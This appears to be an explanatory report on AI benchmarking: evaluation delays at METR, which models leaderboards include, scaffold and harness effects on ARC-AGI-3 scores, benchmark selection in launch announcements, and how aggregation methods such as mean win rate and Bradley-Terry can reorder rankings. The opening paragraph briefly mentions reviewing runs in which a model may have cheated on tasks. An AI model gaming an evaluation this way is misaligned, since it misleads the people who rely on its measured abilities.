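An evaluation by METR typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves. They use a small set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. These runs should take about a day, but they take longer because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

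Publication can take much longer than that. The release dates below come from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and the other dates are from METR's update log:

| Model | Release | METR's result | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
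| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

On 1 April 2026, METR's list included neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.4, so it was an incomplete guide to the state of the art.

On 8 May 2026, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. At least two of them were available to other evaluators, because Google's programming benchmark Android Bench had added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 5 May, according to the change log of Android Developers (2026).

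The gaps are uneven across developers. METR's log lists 14 new models between August 2025 and 8 May 2026, 13 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The other was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The log has no entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.20 Beta, or for DeepSeek V3.1, all released in that period. This selection is defensible if the aim is to watch the models most likely to pose new risks, but it makes the log a poor basis for comparing developers or countries.

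METR similarly prioritized among older models when it enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. One reason METR (2026) gave for leaving a model out of the new version was that the model had been far from the frontier when it was released, and so was unlikely to change the estimated trend.

Staff time is no longer the only difficulty. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a problem that affects only the strongest models. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and their ability to speed up AI research. It reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

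METR's omissions carry over to other collections, such as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its figures directly from METR. A model that METR skips has no time horizon in either place, so comparing the two gives no independent evidence about which models matter.

### Four leaderboards with different rules

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests "every widely available model", according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how AI models lose value. The study used saved copies of the company's leaderboard and later data to reconstruct a record of 785 model versions from 64 developers between April 2024 and October 2026, a much larger set than METR's 14 models in nine months. "Widely available" is open to interpretation. It covers a model that anyone can buy online and excludes one that never leaves its developer, but a model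 sold only in one country, or only to large businesses, could count either way.

Vals AI, which tests models on work in fields such as finance and software, had a smaller list of 41 models on its main index in autumn 2026. The company's home page, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, showed only the best model from each developer. These were the leading scores on 6 October, including two models that the home page's chart left out:

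| Model | Developer | Score | On the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 68.90% | Yes, first |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.04% | Yes, second |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 66.97% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 65.83% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.13% | Yes, third |

GPT-6 Astra was third on the chart but no better than fifth among the models. Vals AI labelled the chart correctly and linked to the full results. Someone choosing a model needs the full list, but the rule helps someone choosing a supplier because it makes room for 17 developers that might otherwise disappear below several versions of Claude and Gemini.

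Android Bench keeps its main table current by moving older models to an archive. On 9 June 2026 it archived seven models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and three from Google). One of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, had been in the table for only nine weeks. Such a table is convenient for programmers who want the latest models, but anyone studying progress has to add the archived results back.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, has one leaderboard for verified results and another for the community, and it ranks competition entries separately. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into interactive environments without giving it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. All the winning programs were open source and could run offline. A commercial model that runs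 only on its developer's servers could not have met those conditions, so winning the competition does not show that a program ranks first among all AI systems.

### What keeps a model out

Evaluators leave out models at several stages, often unintentionally. First, they don't hear about some models. Epoch AI's delay of up to several months for less prominent releases suggests that this mostly affects small developers, and presumably those who announce their work in languages the evaluators don't read.

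The evaluator then needs a way to run the model, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model. Epoch AI could not test Google's PaLM and Gopher, for example, because their developer used them only internally. Lack of access can also exclude weak or obscure models. If a university group publishes a model's parameters but no company offers to run it, the evaluator has to find suitable hardware and set the model up.

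Availability can change within days of a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first gave the model to "a limited set of organizations" and planned to widen access over the next few days. Evaluators outside that group could not test it on the first day, when public interest was probably greatest. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that enthusiasts had been given an early look while sceptics had not. If so, the first independent comparisons came from people the developer had chosen.

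Nationality and location also matter, and the US directive of June 2026 on two Anthropic models is an extreme case. Ordinary commercial limits probably have a milder effect in the other direction, since models offered only in their developer's home market are harder for outsiders to test.

Evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model before its release. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days, and METR tested the model on five tasks. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this at the top of the summary. Such arrangements let evaluators include models that would otherwise be missing, but only from developers that agree to them, and the developer has some say over how long the tests last and what the public reads.

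Terms of service matter when the test questions are secret. If a developer keeps the questions it receives, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and a high score would then be weak evidence of that model's ability. METR therefore runs its private tasks on an open-weight model only if it can find a reliable host that retains none of the data. A less popular model may have no host that qualifies, even though its parameters are free to download.

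Private questions are now common. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the company's main index combines nine tests, and the five private ones carry 60% of the weight. Private questions protect the index against models that have learned the answers, but they make it hard to safely include a developer that insists on keeping the data it receives. ARC Prize's competition avoids this problem by using programs that can run offline, which excludes commercial models available only online.

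The remaining obstacle to including a model is the cost of testing it. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Among the four leading models on the Vals AI index, costs ranged from $15.68 per test for Gemini 4 Argon to $32.14 for Claude Opus 5.5. One pass through Artificial Analysis's index takes 6,252 attempts, counting repeats. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these attempts cost about $4 per task, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. For some benchmarks, Epoch AI takes results from outside sources because running the tests itself would cost too much.

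Evaluators leave out some models because they are too expensive to run and others because they don't notice them. A university group with a small budget can run a free 8-billion-parameter model a hundred times, but may not be able to afford the latest flagship at its highest setting even once. A large evaluation company can pay for the flagship but may never have heard of the small model. The university group's table will tend to understate what AI can do, while the company's will tend to make the field look smaller and more uniform than it is.

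### What counts as one entry

An evaluator who decides to include "GPT-6.2" must still choose which model to test, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two under that number, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Developers also update a model without changing its name, so a score for one version may not apply to a later one. Epoch AI distinguishes versions by putting a date in the entry, as in "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)" on its list of leading models.

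Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much computing power they use to reason before answering. The identifier "glm-5.2_max" in Epoch AI's data on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appears to record such a setting. Whether a model's "low" and "max" settings should be separate entries depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer may care a great deal about the difference because the higher setting usually costs more, but one entry is enough for a list of developers.

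Less visible settings can also affect scores. Anthropic reported 65% on the science test GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same version 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes such gaps to differences in evaluation settings, though developers often don't publish enough detail to find the exact cause. Random guessing would score 25% on the same test, but Yi-34B-Chat scored only 15% because it often failed to write its answers in the format Epoch AI required.

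The scaffold can make a bigger difference than any of these. METR picks a suitable one for each model after trying it on the small practice set, because it wants to know what the model can do with good support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses results from many benchmarks to place models on a common scale, leaves out results from scaffolds built for one test. These scaffolds seldom have results on other benchmarks, so they are of little use for linking tests, and their scores could make a model look much more capable in general than it is.

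ARC-AGI-3 shows how much is at stake. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models with a standard harness, its word for a scaffold, and with a "provider adapter" designed for OpenAI's models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Its score on the standard harness was 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap:

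| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

On the standard harness, the new model gained 7.6 points over the old one. Changing the harness made four to five times as much difference as changing the model. Someone who compared the old model's standard score with the new model's adapted score would see a jump of 37.3 points and might credit all of it to the new model. Comparing the old model's adapted score with the new model's standard score would make OpenAI's new model look almost 30 points worse than the old one.

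Rankings across companies change too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). On that harness it beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.7 points. A table that compares Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% reverses the order, but only Astra was run with specially adapted software. These numbers don't show how much Fable would gain from its own adapter.

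The title of one news article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), overstates the harness's role. The article reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the harness and 37 points higher with it, so the score did not come from the harness alone. The gap may not isolate the harness's effect, because the standard run used maximum reasoning effort, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026), while the run with the harness seems to have used a lower setting. If more effort helps on this test, the harness added even more than the 37 points in the table.

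Scores from a standard harness and from an adapted one are both legitimate. The standard harness suits a ranking of models, and the adapted one an estimate of what AI can do at its best. A table can include both scores if it lists them as separate, clearly labeled entries.

### Launch tables

When a developer announces a new model, it chooses the tests, settings and rivals, and it has an interest in the result. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gave only one score, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, which left it unclear whether Astra met the standard for such work in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence.

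The most systematic evidence on how developers choose benchmarks comes from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). They studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers: 35 closed models, 94 open-weight models and 10 fully open-source models. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the release announcements, 231 in total. Twenty-seven releases mentioned none. They excluded model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, because they wanted to study what developers tell the general public.

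Developers' choices of benchmarks overlapped very little. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, so the chance that two announcements picked at random both include it is only about 22% (0.468 × 0.468). For HMMT 2025, another mathematics test and the fifteenth most popular benchmark, the chance is under 3%. A customer who compares two models using only their makers' announcements will often find no benchmark that both report.

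*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale when it checked which of its 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, appeared in seven. xAI's Grok 4.1 release used two of the 56, a test of flattery and a test of hazardous knowledge, and none of the other ten releases used either.

Some of this variety is harmless, because Baack and colleagues included models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and a mathematics test would not suit a video generator. Their sample represents large developers better than small ones, because they chose the 11 based on performance on Chatbot Arena and inclusion among the notable models in Stanford's *AI Index 2025*. It also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether overlap is increasing or decreasing.

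Other findings are harder to explain by differences between the models. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI switched its label from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and just over half of these came out in 2025. OpenAI created ten of the benchmarks it used.

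Criticism of a benchmark had little visible effect on its use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published evidence. More than 60% of the sample's mentions of that test came after the estimate. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. The inconsistent labels are better evidence for this than the low overlap, because honest developers with different products would also choose different tests.

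Baack and colleagues recorded the tests in each announcement but not the rival models, so their data cannot show how often developers leave out a strong competitor or compare themselves with an old one. Scores on the Vals AI index show how much a developer could gain from such choices. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 58.16%, fourth among the 17 developers' best models. By leaving out Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta could have published a table of correct scores with Muse Spark in first place, about 3 points ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

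Developers can have good reasons to compare only a few models. A developer selling a small, cheap model may reasonably compare it with others of similar size, as the Italian EngGPT2 study did. A company may also want to show existing customers whether an upgrade is worthwhile. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That comparison is useful to Sol users, but it gives no reason to prefer Astra to Claude or Gemini.

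When a company compares a new model with its own older one, other parts of the product can also differ. OpenAI reported that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, finished 1.9 times faster than in its current product. That figure reflects both the new model and an update to Codex, the software that runs it. Customers would get both improvements together, so the figure may describe the product fairly, but a developer who uses different software can't determine from it how much faster the model itself is.

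The hardest omission to spot is a rival's newest model when the table includes an older one, because the company's name still appears. If another developer had launched a model in late November 2026 that scored 68% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, that developer could truthfully have claimed to beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7%. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already out and had scored 70.3%. Many readers would have seen "OpenAI" in the table and assumed the new model had beaten OpenAI's best.

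Timing can excuse some of these omissions. If METR needs one to two weeks for a careful evaluation, a developer can't be expected to include a rival that came out three days before its own launch. The excuse is much weaker for a rival that has been on sale for three months, especially if its score on the same test and harness is already public. Readers can check whether timing explains an omission by comparing each rival's release date with the launch date, and by looking for newer versions on a leaderboard that the developer doesn't run.

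## Why adding or removing one model can reorder the others

Taking Birch out of the invented five-model table left the other four in the same order because each model's average depended only on its own results. The same is true of plain accuracy: a model that answers 150 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly scores 76%, regardless of which other models are tested. Many leaderboards instead use scores that depend on the whole set of models being compared. On those leaderboards, adding a model can move model B above model A even though neither has given any new answers.

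### Mean win rate

Leaderboards often combine tests with different units, such as the percentage of correct answers on one and the time taken in seconds on another, which makes a plain average meaningless. Mean win rate gets round this by counting only which model did better on each task:

mean win rate = comparisons won / (number of tasks × number of other models)

A model that faces 10 others on 4 tasks and wins 30 of the 40 comparisons has a mean win rate of 75%. HELM ranked models this way for years. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, write the rule as

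w(i) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/n) Σₖ I[r(i, k) < r(j, k)]

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of tasks, and r(i, k) is the rank of model i on task k, where 1 is the best. I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This version also compares each model with itself, a comparison it can't win, so every figure is a little lower than under the first formula, but the order of the models is the same.

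Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, L1, L2 and L3, and then add a fourth:

| Tasks | Best to worst, three models | Best to worst, with L4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | L1, L2, L3 | L1, L2, L4, L3 |
| 5 to 7 | L2, L3, L1 | L2, L4, L3, L1 |
| 8 and 9 | L3, L1, L2 | L3, L1, L2, L4 |

L4 does not change the order of the first three on any task. It does change their win rates:

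| Model | Three models | With L4 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10/27 | 16/36 |
| L2 | 10/27 | 19/36 |
| L3 | 7/27 | 9/36 |
| L4 | | 10/36 |

Adding L4 breaks the tie between L1 and L2 and puts L2 ahead, because L2 beats L4 on all nine tasks and L1 beats it on only six. L1 still beats L2 on six of the nine tasks, as before. The paper gives L1's score as 17/36, but its 10 earlier wins plus the six against L4 make 16. L2 leads with either figure.

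L4 is worse than L2 at everything, so L2's developer could put L2 alone in first place by also entering a weaker version of it. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), which used HELM as its test case, called mean win rate "unreliable and gameable".

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has a name for the property that fails here. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the overall order of two models to depend only on how each task orders those two. Let S and S′ be two comparison sets that both contain models x and y, and let R be a model's overall rank:

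if, for every task k, r(x, k) < r(y, k) in S exactly when r(x, k) < r(y, k) in S′,

then R(x) < R(y) in S exactly when R(x) < R(y) in S′.

The "irrelevant alternatives" are all the other models.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) took the 15 models with the highest accuracy on a set of world history questions. They averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer, which gives the same order as mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. World history is one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, and Gordienko and colleagues found flips like this in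 44 of them.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Zhang and Hardt adapt the theorem by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. It covers any method that looks only at the rankings on each task and ignores the size of the gaps. With at least three tasks and three models, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

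- Non-dictatorship: no single task determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
- Pareto efficiency: if every task puts x above y, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Universality: the method produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

The nine-task example shows why these conditions clash. A group of tasks is decisive if the overall ranking must put one model above another whenever every task in the group does. By Pareto efficiency, all nine tasks together are decisive. Suppose that a smaller group, tasks 1 to 4 plus 8 and 9, is also decisive. These six tasks all put L1 above L2, so the overall ranking must too. It must then put L1 above L3, or L3 above L2, or both.

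Only tasks 1 to 4 rank L1 above L3, and only tasks 8 and 9 rank L3 above L2. Either way, the combined ranking follows one part of the group against all other tasks. Independence means this outcome can't depend on where other models rank, and a further step in the proof extends it to every pair of models, so that part is decisive by itself. Universality allows the same pattern in any decisive group, so the argument can be repeated with ever smaller groups until a single task determines the whole ranking, which the first condition forbids.

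Mean win rate meets the other three conditions but fails independence. Majority voting, which puts x above y if x wins on more tasks, meets independence because it compares each pair without regard to any third model. But it doesn't always produce a ranking. In the nine-task example, L1 beats L2 by six tasks to three, L2 beats L3 by seven to two, and L3 beats L1 by five to four, so no ranking is consistent with all three results.

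Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real leaderboards could be, using eleven that rely on mean win rate: one for coding models, three from HELM, and seven from HEIM, which tests image generators. They first ranked only the top fifth of each leaderboard's models, then searched the rest for the models whose addition would disrupt that ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by at least half the possible distance.

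This change is smaller than it sounds for the HEIM tables, which have 26 models each. Their top fifth is about five models, so half the possible distance is two places. In the HELM tables, the top fifth is 13 models, so half the possible distance is six places. The search looked for the worst case, so rankings on a leaderboard that simply adds each new release should usually move less. But someone who could choose which weak models to include might get close to that worst case.

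The leaderboards whose tasks ranked the models more differently tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between this disagreement and the share of pairs that could change order. This makes sense because, under mean win rate, adding a model can't reverse two others if every task ranks them in the same order. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that rankings vary substantially across MMLU's subjects, so such agreement can't be assumed.

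### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling is another way to combine tests with different units. It stretches each test's scores so that the lowest model in the set gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score in the set − lowest score in the set)

It keeps some information about the size of the gaps, but it also depends on the comparison set. Three invented models, A, B and C, take two tests, and then D joins:

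| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Scaled average without D | Scaled average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 80 | 58 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0.39 |
| D | 0 | 40 | | 0 |

Without D, scores on the first test run from 70 to 90, so A's 10-point lead is worth 0.50 on the scaled test. D's zero widens the range to 90 points, which reduces the same lead to 0.11. B's 8-point lead on the second test is worth 0.44 with or without D, because D did no worse there than C. B therefore overtakes A when D is added. D need not be a bad model, since a formatting failure like the one that lowered Yi-34B-Chat's score so much on GPQA Diamond could produce a very low score.

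Measuring each score in standard deviations from the set's average has the same weakness, since the average and standard deviation change when a model joins. Fixing the endpoints without reference to the models tested avoids this. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that its capabilities index sets the score expected from random guessing to 0 and, where a benchmark has a known error rate, the highest achievable score to 1. One version of the mathematics test FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its easier tiers, so the highest achievable score there was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70% regardless of which other models are included.

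### Averages of raw scores

The simplest remedy is to average the scores as they are. HELM's Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores in 2025 because mean win rate depended on which models were compared and reacted to small variations in scores, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Later leaderboards also used mean scores, including the one in *HELM Arabic* (2025) from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM.

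HELM's 2025 leaderboard for long texts shows how much the choice can matter. It has 11 models and five tests. GPT-4.1 comes first under either method, but the order of the next four models changes. The win rates below follow from the published scores, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Model | Mean score | Win rate, all 11 models | Win rate, closed models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65.0% | 68.8% |
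| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72.0% | |

By mean win rate, Llama 4 Maverick goes from last of the four to first, and GPT-4.1 mini goes from first to last. Removing Meta's two open-weight models then moves GPT-4.1 mini ahead of Palmyra X5. Removing models cannot reorder the others when they are ranked by mean score. Each test used only 100 samples, and the four models are so close that chance could explain either order, but a buyer who read only the ranking would not know that.

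Raw averages also have a fault, because they give more weight to tests with widely spread scores. On the same leaderboard, scores for summarising a novel ran from 0.110 to 0.176, while those for one question-answering test ran from 0.35 to 0.70. The gap between the best and worst models therefore affected the mean about five times as much on question answering as on summaries. This difference comes from how the two tests happen to be marked, rather than from any decision that question answering was more important.

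Zhang and Hardt tested this weakness on seven benchmarks that use averages, by calculating what would happen if some of each test's correct answers were replaced with random ones. Randomising half of a test's answers turns a 10-point gap between two models into a 5-point gap, on average, without changing which is ahead, so the test has less weight in the benchmark's average. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst combination of such changes reversed the order of 54% of all pairs. Even with at least half the answers intact on every test, the worst combination could reverse 13% of pairs and move one model about 45 places. Averaging therefore prevents new models from reordering the others, but choices about the tests can still change the ranking.

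Averages also work badly when scores are missing. Suppose one model scores 80 on an easy test and 40 on a hard one, for an average of 60. Another takes only the easy test and scores 70. The second model leads by 10 points although it did worse on the only test they share. Dropping every test with a missing score fixes this but may leave very few tests. The problem is likely to grow in collections designed to keep expanding, unless someone tests the older models on the new material. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a collection of this kind.

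### Bradley-Terry ratings

On Arena, visitors vote between two answers, so there are no raw scores to average. The usual way to turn such votes into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a single strength θᵢ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. On this kind of scale, a lead of one unit means a 73% chance and a lead of two units an 88% chance, according to the essay *General capability*. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make each model's expected number of wins, against the opponents it faced, equal its actual number of wins.

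A model's rating therefore depends on which opponents it faced, as it should. A model that wins 73% of its votes against a rival rated 0 gets a rating of 1, but if it wins the same share against a rival rated 2, it gets a rating of 3. Its plain win rate would be the same in both cases.

The method assumes that a model has the same strength against every opponent and throughout the period, that votes are independent, and that the choice of pairs and prompts does not favour one model. Under these assumptions, adding a model changes the gaps between existing models only by chance. But the assumptions are strong, and the changing mix of models and prompts on Chatbot Arena can break them, in which case a new model can reverse the order of two others.

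Suppose voters compare models A and B 100 times and prefer A 55 times. A's Bradley-Terry rating is then 0.20 higher than B's, which is the natural logarithm of 55/45. They then compare C with each of the other two 100 times. A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 80 to 20. The new ratings are about 0.92 for B, 0.78 for A and 0 for C. Bradley-Terry now predicts that B would win 53.5% of votes against A, although A won 55% of the actual votes between them.

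A loses its lead because B does unusually well against C, perhaps due to some difference in style. Based on the other two results, the formula gives A 83 votes against C, which would have kept A ahead. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry always ranks models by their total wins, which here are 125 for B and 115 for A, so it has the same weakness as mean win rate.

The formula handles missing comparisons much better, because it can compare two models that were never compared directly through shared opponents or a longer chain of comparisons. Without any such chain, the votes contain no information about the gap between the two models. A chain can also be misleading. If B had been compared only with C, the formula would have rated B well above A (1.39 against 0.41), with no direct result between them to correct the estimate.

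### Indices that estimate ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to benchmark scores, with tests in place of opponents. Its method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b measures how quickly scores rise with capability.

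The original procedure starts from the scores alone and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped models with three scores or fewer. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. It also has no natural unit, so the paper set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which express the uncertainty in each estimate, but still estimates capabilities and difficulties together.

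A new model can move the others because it changes the estimated difficulty of the tests. Take four invented models and two tests with slopes of 1:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | |
| Q | | 50% |
| R | 73% | 50% |
| S (new) | 50% | 88% |

Before S is added, R is the only link between the tests. R's scores suggest that Y is one unit harder than X, so Q must be one unit more capable than P. S's scores suggest that Y is two units easier than X. If the fit gives R and S equal weight, Y comes out half a unit easier than X, and P is now half a unit ahead of Q, even though neither has taken another test.

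In practice the effect should be much smaller, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores and has hundreds of models linking its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". But real models have uneven strengths like those of R and S. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs.

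Published scores can also change because of how the index sets its scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which used an April 2026 version, reports that Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose the underlying estimates are 1.8 for Sonnet, 2.6 for GPT-5 and 2.4 for a third model. The third model then scores 145. If new results raise GPT-5's estimate to 2.8, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the third model drops to 142. Its rank is unchanged, but a reader comparing the two scores could think it had got worse.

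A joint fit does not automatically penalize a model for missing scores, which is its main advantage over an average. The estimate is fair as long as the gaps are unrelated to the model's particular strengths. A Claude model with scores only on coding tests would probably look more capable in general than it is. The gaps in Epoch AI's data are not random. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member described its coverage of smaller models as "spottier".

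The Rasch model is a version of the same formula that gives every question the same slope. Stanford CRFM found that when all AI models are tested on the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their average scores do. Adding an AI model that has been tested on all the questions therefore can't reorder the others. The Epoch index lacks this guarantee because many scores are missing and its slopes differ.

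Another option is to estimate the benchmark difficulties once and then hold them fixed, so that each model's result depends only on its own scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for fields such as coding, using benchmark values from the general index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices adjusted for quality, partly follows this approach by first fitting a group of "anchor" benchmarks that link older and newer models and still separate the recent ones. Holding the scale fixed keeps old results stable, but any error in the first estimate carries over into every later result.

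A model can influence such an index without appearing in it. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, uses Kimi K2.7 to set the zero point of its scale. Kimi's runs enter the joint fit, so they help determine the estimates for the twelve agents the paper reports, which do not include Kimi.

### When a stable ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem asks for a method that works on every conceivable combination of rankings, and real results may be more orderly than that. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues give up universality and ask when majority voting produces a proper ranking. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and length of answer, and they look at one dataset at a time. They prove that any one of three patterns is enough to rule out cycles, and that majority voting then meets all of Arrow's other conditions:

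- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.
- Group-separable: any selection of three or more models contains a group that each metric puts either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Distance-restricted: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two also require an odd number of metrics, at least three.

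Their example of a single-peaked result comes from MMLU's questions on human ageing. On accuracy, a newer version of GPT-4 ranks first, followed by an older version and then GPT-3.5. On speed, the order is reversed. On length of answer, the older GPT-4 ranks first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 last. Each metric puts a different model first, but the models still fit on a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so there is no cycle.

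How often the patterns occur depends mainly on the metrics. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held in all subjects in 99% of combinations when every metric was a form of accuracy, but in only 33% when the metrics included speed or length. The patterns guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but it can also produce one without them. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

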